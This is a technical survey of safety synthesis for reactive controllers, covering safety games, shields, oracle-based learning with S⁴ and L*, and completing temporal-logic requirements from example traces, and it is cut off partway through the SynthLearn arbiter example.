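# Safety synthesis without a full specification

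## Safety synthesis and the ways a requirement can be incomplete

Safety synthesis is the automatic construction of a controller that never breaks a stated requirement, whatever its environment does. The requirement, which much of the literature calls a "specification", is the rule that separates a system's acceptable behaviour from unacceptable behaviour. The controller is a program that chooses outputs or actions in response to inputs, and the plant is the physical or software system it acts on, such as a robot, a car or a bus on a chip. Verification checks a finished system against a requirement, whereas synthesis produces the system from the requirement. In *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Yin, Gao and Yu (2024) date the field to the 1980s, when computer scientists working on software and control engineers working on discrete-event systems took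 up what turned out to be much the same problem.

The textbook procedure is simple enough to run by hand, but it needs a complete requirement. Often only part of the requirement is written down, and the rest has to come from answers to questions, example runs, an expert's demonstrations, human judgements or a list of candidate rules. Each of these sources changes some part of the procedure.

### Controllers, safety and liveness

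At each time step, or tick, a finite-state controller reads an input, moves to a state and emits an output. Könighofer (2020), in *Bounded Synthesis for Safety Specifications*, writes such a controller as a Moore machine, which has a finite set of states, a starting state, a function that maps a state and an input to the next state, and a function that assigns an output to each state. Her example has one input r (a request), one output g (a grant) and the requirement that a grant must follow every request in the next tick. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences in time, this is G(r → X g), where G means "always" and X means "in the next step". A machine with two states can meet this requirement. A request sends it to the state that gives the grant, and a tick without a request sends it to the state that withholds the grant.

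The controller cannot choose r, so it needs an answer for every possible sequence of requests. A fixed plan of outputs would not do.

In 1977 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport distinguished safety requirements, which say that something bad never happens, from liveness requirements, which say that something good eventually happens. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider later made the distinction exact. As *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) summarises it, a finite part of a run is enough to refute a safety property for good, whereas any finite run can still continue into one that meets a liveness property. The elevator in *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) should eventually go to every floor where somebody called it. This is a liveness requirement, because a passenger who has waited an hour cannot prove a violation when the elevator may still come.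 "The elevator never moves with its doors open" is a safety requirement, because one moment of such movement violates it, whatever happens later.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, Yin and colleagues write the reach-avoid task of robotics as F Goal ∧ G ¬Bad (F means "eventually"), where F Goal is the liveness part and G ¬Bad is the safety part. Restricting synthesis to safety therefore leaves out liveness requirements, though deadlines can recover a good part of them. "The elevator arrives within three minutes" is a safety property, since any violation can be detected when the third minute ends. The restriction also has a practical reason. Bloem, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Synthesis Sans Specification*, point out that under "every request should eventually be granted" every finite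 run is acceptable so far, so a learner who asks about finite runs would hear "yes" each time and learn nothing.

### The safety game and its winning region

A safety game turns the search for a controller into a computation on states. Each state records the condition of the plant and whatever the requirement depends on from the past, such as a request that has not yet been granted. In the version in *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016), the environment starts each round by choosing the inputs that the controller cannot influence. The controller then chooses the signals it controls, and a fixed transition rule determines the next state. The controller wins if the play never reaches a state that violates the requirement. The winning region is the set of states from which some controller can guarantee a win.

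The classical algorithm works backward from failure. Let F be the failure set, the states in which the requirement has already failed. The algorithm builds a growing sequence of doomed sets:

D₀ = F

Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ ∪ { s : for some input, every action leads from s into Dₖ }

The set Dₖ holds the states from which the environment can force failure within k steps. Because there are finitely many states, the sequence eventually stops growing, and its final value D is the set of all states from which the environment can force failure. *AbsSynthe* (2014) writes D as a least fixpoint, μX.(F ∪ UPRE(X)), where UPRE(X) contains the states from which the environment can force a visit to X in one step.

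The states outside D form the winning region. From each of these states, the controller has, for every input, at least one action that leads to a state outside D. If it always takes such an action, the system never enters D, and so never enters F. If the starting state is in D, no controller can satisfy the requirement, and the synthesis tool reports it as unrealizable.

Safety games are also convenient because the controller needs no memory beyond the current game state, and computing it takes time proportional to the size of the game graph. But the graph can be very large. Sixteen yes-or-no variables already describe 65,536 states, and solving games given as compact formulas is EXPTIME-complete. In *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games*, Geeraerts, Goossens and Stainer (2014) add that storing the finished controller as a table with one line per state is also unrealistic, and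 they look for shorter descriptions.

### A car in front of a wall

A car is d cells from a wall and has speed v, where v is 0, 1, 2 or 3. At each step the controller changes the speed by at most 1, and the car then moves as many cells as its new speed. The failure set contains every state with d ≤ 0, at any speed.

The first pass finds states from which the car hits the wall on its next move even if it brakes as hard as it can. At (d,v) = (1,2) the car can slow only to speed 1, which takes it to d = 0. At (1,3) and (2,3) it can slow only to speed 2, which takes it to d = −1 and d = 0 respectively. These three states join the doomed set. The first pass does not add (3,3), because braking to speed 2 leads to (1,2), where the car has not yet hit the wall. But (1,2) is now doomed, and keeping speed 3 would hit the wall at once, so the second pass adds (3,3). The third pass adds nothing. From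 (4,3) the car can brake through (2,2) and (1,1) and stop at (1,0), one cell short of the wall.

| Speed v | Doomed from the start | First pass adds | Second pass adds | Winning region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | d ≤ 0 | none | none | d ≥ 1 |
| 1 | d ≤ 0 | none | none | d ≥ 1 |
| 2 | d ≤ 0 | d = 1 | none | d ≥ 2 |
| 3 | d ≤ 0 | d = 1, 2 | d = 3 | d ≥ 4 |

A direct calculation gives the same result as the table. A car that brakes as hard as it can from speed v still covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 0 = v(v − 1)/2 cells, so it is safe exactly when d > v(v − 1)/2.

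The winning region determines the controller, which may choose any speed within reach that leads to a state in that region. This allows speed 0 at any distance in the winning region, speed 1 from d = 2, speed 2 from d = 4 and speed 3 from d = 7.

A wall alone poses little challenge, so we now let the environment move too. At any step it may put ice under the car, which adds one cell to every movement of at least one cell. The first pass now adds five states, (1,2), (2,2), (1,3), (2,3) and (3,3), and the second adds (4,3) and (5,3). Seven states outside the failure set are now doomed instead of four, although the requirement is the same.

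Control engineers call the final doomed set the backward reachable tube of the failure set F. It contains F and every other state from which the environment can force failure whatever the controller does. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) defines the tube for continuous-time systems. A state is safe if some control policy keeps the trajectory outside F at every later time against every disturbance policy, and the tube is the complement of the safe states. The paper builds on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a numerical method that computes how close the system comes to F under the best control and the worst disturbance. For the car on dry ground, that closest approach is d − v(v − 1)/2. The failure set depends only on where the wall is, but the tube also depends on the brakes and the ice. Someone learning a constraint by watching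 a careful driver can easily confuse the two, because the driver avoids both.

### Shields

The winning region can also be used to supervise a controller obtained another way. A shield is a component that checks a controller's proposed actions while it runs and replaces those that break the requirement. *Shield Synthesis* (2015) builds one by solving a safety game. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and reward. Such a program has to explore, which means trying new actions to gather information (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Without a shield, some of those actions may be disastrous.

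*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two places to put the shield. A pre-shield removes unsafe actions before the learner chooses, and a post-shield lets the learner choose and blocks the action if it is unsafe. Suppose the car is at (5,2) and the learner proposes speed 3, which would lead to the doomed state (2,3). A post-shield substitutes speed 2, and the car arrives at (3,2). A pre-shield would have offered only speeds 1 and 2.

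A shield can be built without knowing how the learner works inside, but its designer needs the safety requirement and at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* presents this as the method's main drawback. An error in either the requirement or the model carries over into the shield. Classical shields rule out failure altogether and forbid only the actions they must. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can keep both of these strong guarantees when the requirement allows a small probability of failure.

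### What happens when a clause is missing

The car starts at d = 7 with speed 0, and its requirement has two clauses. It must never reach d ≤ 0, and it must be exactly one cell from the wall at least once within the first four steps. Both clauses are safety properties, with a step counter in the state to track the deadline. Only one sequence of speeds satisfies both: 1, 2, 2, 1, and then 0 forever.

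Without the deadline, a controller that never moves the car satisfies the remaining requirements, and a synthesis tool may well return it. It may be the most likely result, because designers of synthesis tools usually prefer controllers that fit into small circuits, and a circuit whose output never changes is among the smallest possible.

If we instead delete the wall clause and restore the deadline, the speeds 1, 2, 3 bring the car to d = 1 in three steps, one step before the deadline. At the next step the car cannot go slower than 2, so it drives through the wall even though the controller has met its requirement in full.

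The algorithm worked correctly in both cases. It returns some controller that satisfies the formula, but not necessarily the one the designer had in mind. Könighofer's rule about requests is incomplete in the same way, because a one-state machine that grants at every tick satisfies it without ever reading r. Shields for AI agents that operate software tools can have the same problem. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) shows that a shield which permits only the action "halt" meets any risk limit, however strict, as long as the agent does not start in an unsafe state. The paper calls this shield "safe and useless". Its remedy is to add the missing requirement as an objective, so that the shield leaves the agent as much freedom as it can within the risk limit.

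Designers cannot always fix an incomplete requirement by writing a better one. Bloem and colleagues observe that a full specification is often as hard to write as the system itself, which removes much of the reason for synthesising the system. Some rules are also hard to express as formulas. Qadri and colleagues mention an off-road vehicle that should avoid terrain on which it would tip over. Any driver understands this rule, but to formalise it, someone would have to define that terrain in terms of slope, soil, speed and load.

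Omitted requirements are also hard to notice, because the synthesis tool still returns a controller and gives no warning. Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, contrast this with demanding too much, in which case the tool reports that no controller exists and can often produce the inputs that defeat every attempt. As an example of an omission, their paper describes an arbiter, a device that shares a resource between two processes, that satisfies all of its formulas but grants access in strict alternation regardless of the requests.

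A tool also cannot simply test whether a requirement is complete. Kress-Gazit and Torfah call a requirement complete if every controller that satisfies it is correct with respect to the user's intent, and that intent is not part of the tool's input. A tool can help a little by producing a "skeleton" of the controller, which marks each output in each state as true, false or open. "Open" means that the requirement allowed either value and the tool chose one. The skeleton shows the designer where a clause may be missing, but not what the clause should be, so that information has to come from outside the tool.

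### Which part is missing, and what can replace it

"Incomplete requirement" covers several different situations, because a safety game has several ingredients and any of them may be unknown.

The rule itself may be missing, in whole or in part. For example, the car's designer may know the brakes and the road but not know about the second obstacle, or may be unable to write a formula for the terrain on which the car tips over. F is then unknown in the game, so the backward computation has no starting point.

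In other cases the designer knows the rule but not the assumptions about the environment. Many tools take a requirement of the form "if the environment behaves like this, the controller achieves that", and leaving out the first half changes the result. Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe an arbiter that must answer every request but may give grants only while an outside signal is on. No such arbiter exists if the signal can stay off for ever, but adding the assumption that the signal keeps coming back on makes the requirement realizable. An assumption can also be too optimistic. A controller that assumes dry ground takes the car through (4,3), and the car crashes if the ground is icy.

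Third, there may be no accurate model of the plant. The designer can say which states count as failure but not where an action leads, and the algorithm needs that information on every pass.

Finally, a requirement may lack numerical limits. Some constraints forbid states, while others cap an accumulated quantity such as fuel, wear or risk. The user of a probabilistic shield must supply both a safety property and a threshold, and a designer who knows that crashes are bad may not know whether to set the threshold at one in a thousand or one in a million.

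Several kinds of evidence can take the place of the missing part:

- An oracle, which may be a person, a test or an existing program, can answer yes or no when a learner asks whether a behaviour is acceptable.
- Example runs, good ones and sometimes bad ones, can narrow down a temporal rule that a designer has written only in part.
- Demonstrations, the recorded runs of an expert who respects the unknown rule, point to a constraint wherever the expert passed up a more rewarding course.
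- Human judgements about particular runs, and the written policies of an organisation, can locate a limit that nobody has expressed as a formula.
- A set of candidate rules, perhaps with a probability for each, allows a controller to prefer actions that are acceptable under most or all of them.
- Measurements of how the plant responds can replace its model, an approach that Yin and colleagues survey under the name of data-driven synthesis.
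- The game graph can supply missing assumptions about the environment, which *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (2023) derives from the same kind of fixpoint computation that yields the winning region.

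## Learning a controller by asking which behaviour is allowed

If nobody has written the requirement down but an oracle can tell whether a given run is acceptable, a learner can build a controller from the oracle's answers. The learner can choose which runs to ask about, unlike a method that starts from a fixed set of example runs. *Safety Synthesis Sans Specification*, a November 2020 preprint by Bloem and colleagues, proposes an algorithm for this called S⁴, after the four initials of the title.

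### Angluin's L*

S⁴ extends L*, an algorithm that Angluin introduced in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987). L* reconstructs an unknown regular language, a set of words that some finite-state machine can recognise, by putting two kinds of query to an oracle. In a membership query, it asks whether a given word belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, it presents a complete machine and asks whether it is correct. If the machine is wrong, the oracle returns a word that it misclassifies.

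The learner stores the answers in an observation table. Each row represents a word that leads the unknown machine to some state, each column represents a continuation to try from that state, and each entry records the answer for the word followed by the continuation. If two rows differ, some continuation gets different answers after the two words, so the words must lead to different states. Fisman (2018) explains in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* that this works because even an infinite table, with a row and a column for every word, would have only finitely many distinct rows, one for each state of the smallest machine.

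*Model Learning* (Vaandrager, 2017) gives a small example with a machine that produces outputs instead of accepting words. The machine has inputs a and b. At first all rows of the learner's table look alike, since a produces A and b produces B, so the learner conjectures a machine with a single state. The oracle replies with the input bba, for which the real machine's last output is C instead of A. The learner adds bba and its prefixes as rows, and then ba as a column. The table now has three distinct rows, and the three-state machine built from them is correct.

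L* uses membership and equivalence queries, and the number it needs is polynomial in the size of the smallest machine and the length of the longest counterexample. Fisman reports Angluin's proofs that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the regular languages from either kind of query alone.

### Many acceptable controllers

L* assumes there is one right answer, but a safety requirement usually permits many controllers. For example, the rule "after an output o, do not output o in the next tick" permits a controller that outputs o on every even tick and another that outputs o on every odd tick. If some of the oracle's answers fit the even controller and others fit the odd one, a learner that tries to build a single machine from all of them will fail.

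Asking "what is the output after these inputs?" does not help either. Bloem and colleagues consider a requirement that allows everything. The oracle could then answer with an o followed by one tick without o, then an o followed by two ticks without, then three, and so on. Every answer is acceptable, but no finite machine produces this sequence, because the gaps keep growing.

S⁴ therefore has a different goal. Let U be the set of all acceptable sequences of inputs and outputs. S⁴ looks for a controller whose every run lies inside U. The controller can leave out any part of U as long as it still responds to every possible sequence of inputs.

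Another approach is to learn U with L*, treating each input-output pair as a letter, and then solve an ordinary safety game on the result. This requires an equivalence oracle for all of U, including behaviour that the controller never shows. U can also be far more complicated than the controller. In one of Bloem and colleagues' examples, no finite machine recognises U, because whether some runs are allowed depends on whether a block of a's is followed by equally many b's. Yet S⁴ needs only one conjecture to find an allowed controller, which outputs 2 for ever.

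### Questions about sets of outputs

S⁴ deals with the many possible controllers by keeping several outputs open at once. Its two kinds of query reflect this.

A symbolic membership query contains a sequence of inputs and, for every tick except the last, a set of outputs that the controller might have produced. The oracle returns all outputs for the last tick that are acceptable after every combination of outputs from the earlier sets. If there are none, it returns the empty set and a concrete run that breaks the requirement.

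In a symbolic conjecture query, the learner presents a controller, which may permit several outputs in a state, and asks whether all its runs are acceptable. If not, the oracle returns an unacceptable run. Unlike an equivalence oracle, it never returns an acceptable run that the controller fails to produce. The query closely resembles the subset query, which Angluin (1988) lists alongside membership and equivalence queries in *Queries and Concept Learning*.

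An arbiter with a request signal r and a grant signal g illustrates the membership query. The arbiter must grant each request either in the same tick or in the next. If a request arrives in the first tick, both outputs are acceptable, so the answer to the query is {g, ¬g}. If another request arrives in the second tick, the learner asks which outputs are acceptable regardless of the first output. A controller that withheld the first grant must now give it, while one that already gave it may output either g or ¬g. Only g is acceptable in both cases, so the answer is {g}.

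Infinitely many controllers satisfy this rule. For instance, a controller could grant immediately for the first thousand ticks and one tick late after that. A single symbolic controller can represent many of these controllers.

### The algorithm step by step

The observation table in S⁴ has input histories as rows, input continuations as columns and sets of outputs as entries. Row A *covers* row B if each output set in A is a subset of the corresponding set in B. A state built from A can then replace one built from B, because every output it might produce is also acceptable for B.

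1. Start with a single table whose only row is the empty history.
2. Fill the empty entries with symbolic membership queries, shortest histories first. Each query includes the output sets that the table already holds for the earlier ticks.
3. If an answer is the empty set, split the table, as described below.
4. Otherwise choose as the *basis* the rows that no other row covers, and add a row for every extension of a basis row by one input. Repeat the filling until some basis row covers each of these extensions. The table is then closed.
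5. Extract a controller. Every basis row becomes a state, and its own output set becomes the set of outputs permitted there. On each input, the controller moves to any basis row that covers the extended row.
6. Ask a conjecture query about this controller. If the oracle accepts it, stop. If not, cut the counterexample down to its shortest unacceptable prefix, add the prefixes and suffixes of its input sequence as columns, and return to step 2.

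Adding these columns always makes progress, because some row loses its cover and becomes a new state, a state loses a transition, or the table turns out to be infeasible. Bloem and colleagues show that one well-chosen suffix is enough, and a search along the counterexample finds it.

S⁴ works on all its tables in turn, one step at a time, so a table that never settles cannot delay the others. If no tables remain, it reports that no controller exists. After a successful conjecture, the designer can choose one output and one successor wherever several remain, and the resulting ordinary controller still satisfies the requirement.

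### An arbiter that may never grant twice running

Suppose the arbiter's rule has a second clause that forbids grants in two consecutive ticks. After a first request, both outputs are still acceptable. If a second request follows, the controller must not grant if it granted the first, but must grant if it withheld the first grant. No output is valid for both histories, so the oracle returns the empty set with a counterexample, such as two grants in a row.

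To split the table, S⁴ makes one copy for each position in the counterexample. In each copy, it removes the counterexample's output at that position and erases the entries for all longer histories, since they depended on that output. This loses no acceptable controller, because any such controller must differ from the counterexample somewhere, and the copy for the first position where it differs still contains it.

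In the preprint's worked run, two tables remain after the split. One withholds the first grant and the other gives it. (The printed pseudocode takes a small detour. Its second copy removes the grant at the second request but leaves both outputs open at the first, and later splits have to settle that.) The table that begins with a grant looks like this when it is closed:

| Input history | Output now | If a request comes next | If no request comes next | Role |
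|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | g | ¬g | ¬g | state |
| ¬r | either | ¬g | ¬g | covered by r |
| r, r | ¬g | g | g | state |
| r, ¬r | ¬g | either | either | covered by r, r |
| r, r, r | g | ¬g | ¬g | covered by r |
| r, r, ¬r | g | ¬g | ¬g | covered by r |

The controller has three states. On any first input, it moves from the initial state to state r and grants. Each later input, whatever it is, switches the controller between state "r, r", where it withholds the grant, and state r, where it grants again. It therefore grants on every odd tick, regardless of whether there is a request.

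The other table gives nearly the same controller. It uses the first input to decide whether to grant at once or one tick later, and then it alternates too. Strict alternation satisfies both clauses, since every request meets a grant in the same tick or the next, but it is also the behaviour that Kress-Gazit and Torfah used to illustrate a missing requirement. The covering rule makes this outcome more likely. After a tick without a request, either output is acceptable, but S⁴ lets the stricter row r represent that history, which saves a state but removes the option of waiting. If the designer wants grants only in response to requests, the oracle has to reject the others.

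### Acceptable so far

A positive answer to a membership query means that the run has some acceptable continuation, but the controller may be unable to bring one about because the environment might prevent it. In the safety game, the run may already have reached a doomed state.

One of Bloem and colleagues' test cases is a combination lock, which the environment opens by sending requests at ticks given by the Fibonacci numbers. If it does so correctly, grants must match requests from then on. If it makes a mistake, any grant by the arbiter is a violation, including one made before the mistake. A grant in the first tick passes a membership query because the environment might still enter the right combination. But the environment can turn that grant into a violation by entering a wrong one, so a correct controller has to wait. S⁴ detects this only when a later query returns the empty set, and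 then it has to split the table.

### Termination and the number of queries

The bounds for S⁴ depend on the number of possible inputs, |Σ|, and on three other quantities:

- The rank n measures how many kinds of history U distinguishes by what may follow them. It plays the part that the number of states plays for L*.
- The incompatibility m is the largest number of controllers inside U that conflict pairwise. Two controllers conflict if some symbolic query that keeps the outputs of both open returns the empty set.
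- The length of the longest counterexample is ℓ.

If U has finite rank and some controller satisfies it, S⁴ terminates and returns one. When m = 1, S⁴ never splits a table, and the proof bounds the basis by n rows and hence the whole table by n + n|Σ| rows. Each counterexample adds a basis row or removes at least one covering relation between two rows, so S⁴ makes O((n|Σ|)²) conjecture queries. Each counterexample also adds at most 2ℓ columns, so S⁴ makes O(ℓ(n|Σ|)³) symbolic membership queries.

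With conflicting controllers the bounds become

O((mn|Σ|)²) conjecture queries and O(mℓ(n|Σ|)³) symbolic membership queries.

These are polynomial in m, but m can be large. Bloem and colleagues prove only that m is finite whenever n is, and they leave computing it from a formula or an automaton to future work. The number of inputs also doubles with each additional input signal.

The exact polynomials should be treated with some caution. As printed, the definition of rank compares two input histories across all their acceptable outputs. The history "one request" in the second arbiter is then not equivalent to itself, because giving and withholding the grant lead to different futures. One could instead count the different futures of input-output histories, but a row in S⁴ follows a set of such histories, and there can be many more sets than futures. The preprint does not resolve this, and several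 of its proofs are sketches.

### The experiments

Bloem and colleagues tested a prototype on ten families of small problems, nearly all of them arbiters. Five of the runs show the range:

| Run | Task | States | Concrete membership queries | Conjecture queries | Splits | Tables generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Grant now or next, never twice running | 3 | 18 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 7-3 | Three clients, each served within two ticks of its request | 4 | 6,233 | 1 | 4 | 399 |
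| 8-4 | Four clients, one grant at a time | 22 | 283,809 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 9-7 | Grants that repeat earlier requests after a fixed delay | 268 | 1,996,801 | 7 | 48 | 483 |
| 10-4 | Combination lock | 12 | 36,042 | 7 | 155 | 40,850 |

Run 9-7 produced the largest controller. To repeat requests after a delay, a controller must store every pending request, so its size roughly doubles with each additional tick of delay. S⁴ made 17,083 symbolic membership queries in this run, about one for every 117 concrete queries. The oracle took more than four and a half hours to answer the queries.

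The lock in run 10-4 was difficult for a different reason. Its controller has only 12 states, and the oracle spent about two seconds on it, but the learner took more than eight minutes to work through 40,850 tables. The size of the finished controller is therefore a poor guide to search time. The column of splits lists 155 for this run, but each split makes at most one copy per step of the counterexample, so 155 splits could produce that many tables only if the counterexamples were about 260 steps long. Perhaps the column counts only the splits that led to the successful table.

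Adding clients led to many more membership queries, even without conflicts. In the family that includes run 8-4, the number of concrete membership queries rose from 75 with one client to 283,809 with four, although S⁴ kept a single table throughout. But no run in any family used more than nine conjecture queries.

### Does the oracle already contain the requirement?

To accept a conjectured machine, the oracle has to rule out a violation for every sequence of inputs. An oracle that can do this reliably seems to contain the whole requirement already. If so, the designer could give the requirement to an ordinary synthesis tool and skip the questions.

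The experiments do not answer this objection. According to the preprint's appendix, Bloem and colleagues generated the target languages from specifications of arbiters, most of which they give as temporal formulas. For most experiments, the membership oracle expanded the formula into a disjunction of simple cases and checked the proposed run against it. This check is NP-hard, so the oracle often took longer than the learner. A complete requirement therefore existed in every experiment, but the learner had no access to it. The experiments show that S⁴ can recover a controller from correct answers, but they do not test whether correct answers are available when nobody has a formula.

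The objection has less force against membership queries, because a person may recognise a bad run without being able to state the rule it breaks. But the number of questions is a problem. Someone answering one concrete query per second without a break would need 23 days to finish run 9-7. There are few conjecture queries, but each covers infinitely many runs, which a person cannot check by inspection.

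Bloem and colleagues reply that the answers can come from black-box systems. Their example is the Amazon Prime Video app, which has to work on phones, televisions, laptops and tablets from many makers. Its testers may have recordings from all these devices without knowing which device produced each one. The devices behave differently, so the recordings conflict, but no single device has to match all of them. A membership query means running the devices and observing what they do. Random tests would replace conjecture queries, so the guarantee would no longer be exact.

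Experience with ordinary model learning makes the first half of this reply plausible. Vaandrager describes a group that built a Lego robot to press the keys of a smartcard reader for internet banking, and the learned model revealed a security flaw. Another group learned models of bank cards, with four to eight states each, using between 855 and 1,696 queries per card. None of these oracles contained a written requirement. But each was a single device with one fixed behaviour, so the learner did not face the conflicts that S⁴ was designed for.

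A learner that queries black-box devices finds out what they do, including their faults, which may not be what anyone wants. In the Prime Video example, S⁴ would produce a model of the app's environment, which the team would use to look for bugs in the app. Bloem and colleagues want such a model to include as many device behaviours as possible, but S⁴ stops at the first table whose controller the oracle accepts. When devices conflict, the model leaves out behaviour from the other tables, and the team would miss a bug that appears only on devices with that behaviour.

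### Oracles that may answer "don't know"

A learner can also cope with several right answers without splitting tables. Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot (2026), in *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher*, consider a learner that may return any language from a target class. The oracle answers "yes" if every language in the class contains the word, "no" if none does, and "don't know" otherwise. It can also give partial information of the form "if this word belongs, so does that one".

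Their algorithm keeps a single table and leaves a blank wherever the oracle cannot answer. A SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, then looks for a way to fill the blanks so that the table describes a machine. If it finds none, it identifies a small set of constraints that cannot all hold, and the algorithm uses these to decide which rows to add. Where S⁴ would open several tables, this algorithm lets the solver choose how to fill the blanks and revises that choice later.

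Stan and colleagues compared their program with Nerode, an earlier tool that keeps a queue of tables, on the task of finding a regular language that contains one given set of words and excludes another. Their program solved 98 per cent of the instances in 6 seconds on average, while Nerode solved 96 per cent in 24 seconds. In the worst case, the number of rows can still grow exponentially. They tested the program on separating languages and proving systems safe, not on building controllers that react to inputs, so it remains open whether the method would have avoided the 40,850 tables of the combination lock.

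A "don't know" answer might suit a designer who is undecided about some behaviour, but only membership queries allow it. The oracle must still decide exactly whether a finished proposal belongs to the target class, so the objection about conjecture queries applies here too.

### When the requirement is known and the game is too large

Other researchers use the same exchange of proposals and counterexamples even though they have the full requirement. *Learning-Based Synthesis of Safety Controllers* (Neider and Markgraf, 2019) covers games whose rules and safe states are known, but which have so many states, perhaps infinitely many, that the backward computation would never finish. The learner proposes a *winning set*, a set of safe states that includes every starting state and in which the controller can keep the play forever. It need not contain the whole winning region.

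The teacher is a program that reasons about the game symbolically. It does not know a winning set in advance, but it can check a proposed one by looking for four kinds of error:

- a starting state that the set leaves out;
- an unsafe state that the set includes;
- a state in the set from which every move of the controller leaves the set;
- a state in the set from which some move of the environment leaves the set.

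Neider and Markgraf illustrate this with a robot that moves one unit left or right along the real line at each turn. The controller chooses the move when the robot is in [0,1), [2,3) and so on, and the environment chooses when it is in the intervals in between. The robot starts somewhere in [0,1) and must never go below 0.

Suppose the learner proposes [0,1). The teacher rejects this because the controller has to leave the interval on its first move. The learner then tries [0,2), but the environment can move the robot from position 1 to 2. The next proposal, [0,3), passes every check. From either end of this set the controller moves the robot to the middle, and from the middle the environment can only send it back to one of the ends. The controller can therefore win by keeping the robot within [0,3), even though the game has uncountably many states. Neider and Markgraf represent the proposed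 sets as decision trees, and their learner is guaranteed to find a winning set if a suitable one can be represented this way.

The perfect-oracle objection does not apply here, since nobody claims that the requirement is missing. The method exploits the fact that checking a proposal can be much easier than finding a correct one. Bloem and colleagues mention a similar use for S⁴. To apply it to temporal formulas, they suggest building faster membership oracles with the known optimisations for translating formulas into automata.

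Known games also have several correct answers, which is again a problem for L*. Markgraf, Hong and colleagues (2020) solve this in *Parameterized Synthesis with Safety Properties* with a teacher they call "strict but generous". It answers membership queries about one particular set, the safe configurations that play can reach from the start, so its answers never conflict. But it accepts any winning set the learner proposes. In one of their examples, the controller's robot must stay close to another robot on a grid of any size, and it can win by always moving onto the other robot's square. The teacher can decide each membership query because every configuration belongs to a grid of fixed size, and the game on that grid is finite.

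## Using example runs to complete or infer a temporal rule

An oracle has to answer whatever the learner asks, but often a designer has only a few recorded or hand-written runs and nobody to answer further questions. If the core of the requirement already exists as a formula, these runs can steer a synthesis tool towards one of the many controllers that the formula permits. If there is no formula, a learner can try to infer one from the runs.

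### Linear temporal logic

Both uses rely on linear temporal logic (LTL), which includes the operators G, F and X from the earlier sections. An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite run. At each tick of the run, certain basic statements are true, such as r₁ ("process 1 requests access") or g₁ ("process 1 gets access"). G ("always") and F ("eventually") include the current tick, and X refers to the next one. A fourth operator, U, joins two formulas, and φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") means that ψ holds at some point and φ holds at every tick before it.

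Here are three formulas about an arbiter with two processes:

- G(¬g₁ ∨ ¬g₂) means that the two processes never have access at the same time. This is a safety property.
- G(r₁ → F g₁) means that every request by process 1 eventually leads to a grant, which is a liveness property.
- ¬g₁ U r₁ means that process 1 gets no access before its first request, and also that this request does come.

No arbiter can guarantee the third formula, because the environment may never send the request. Designers therefore often use a weaker operator, W, which doesn't require the second part to ever happen. An arbiter can satisfy ¬g₁ W r₁ by withholding the grant until the request arrives.

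### Two short traces for an arbiter

Balachander, Filiot and Raskin (2023), in *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints*, start from the core formula for mutual exclusion:

G(¬g₁ ∨ ¬g₂) ∧ G(r₁ → F g₁) ∧ G(r₂ → F g₂)

They gave it to three synthesis tools, Acacia-Bonzai, BoSy and Strix. All three returned a controller that ignores the requests and grants access to the processes in turn. This strict alternation satisfies the formula, and Kress-Gazit and Torfah used it as an example of an omission.

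One remedy is to write more formulas. The online demonstration of Strix adds three kinds, which forbid grants that no process has requested. With these, Strix produces a nine-state controller, which Balachander and colleagues consider too complicated for the problem. Under the definitions in their appendix, one of the added formulas also forbids a grant in the same tick as a process's first request, although an arbiter with no other request to serve has no reason to wait.

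They propose to keep the core formula and add two example traces:

1. Nobody requests access, and nobody gets it. Then process 1 requests access and gets it at once. Then process 2 does the same.
2. Both processes request access, and process 1 gets it. In the next tick nobody requests anything, and process 2 gets its turn.

The first tick of the first trace rules out the round-robin controller, which always grants somebody access. The SynthLearn algorithm uses the core formula and these two traces to build the controller that an engineer would probably have drawn by hand.

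Traces are easier to write than formulas or controllers because the designer chooses the inputs as well as the outputs. A trace only has to cover the inputs the designer has in mind, while a controller must respond to every possible input.

### Merging states without losing the formula

SynthLearn builds a Mealy machine, a controller whose output depends on its current state and current input. It first arranges the example traces as a tree, with one state for each prefix of a trace. The tree is missing many transitions, which Balachander and colleagues call "holes", because the examples do not cover every input.

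In the first phase, SynthLearn goes through the states of the tree from the shortest history to the longest and tries to merge each with an earlier one. A merge must pass two tests. The merged states must not require different outputs for the same input, either immediately or further along the tree. It must also remain possible to fill the holes so that the whole machine satisfies the core formula. The first test comes from RPNI, a standard algorithm for learning automata from examples, and the second is new.

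For the arbiter, the starting state merges with the state after a tick without requests. Neither of them can merge with the state after a joint request. They already disagree about what to do when no request arrives, since the starting state gives no grant and the other must grant process 2. Balachander and colleagues point to a second conflict, which an ordinary learner would not look for. If the machine returned to the same state after each joint request, two processes that kept asking together would see process 1 win every time, and process 2 would wait for ever. All the remaining states merge with the starting state, which leaves two:

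| State | No request | Only process 1 | Only process 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is waiting | no grant, stay | grant 1, stay | grant 2, stay | grant 1, process 2 now waits |
| Process 2 is waiting | grant 2, nobody waits | hole | hole | hole |

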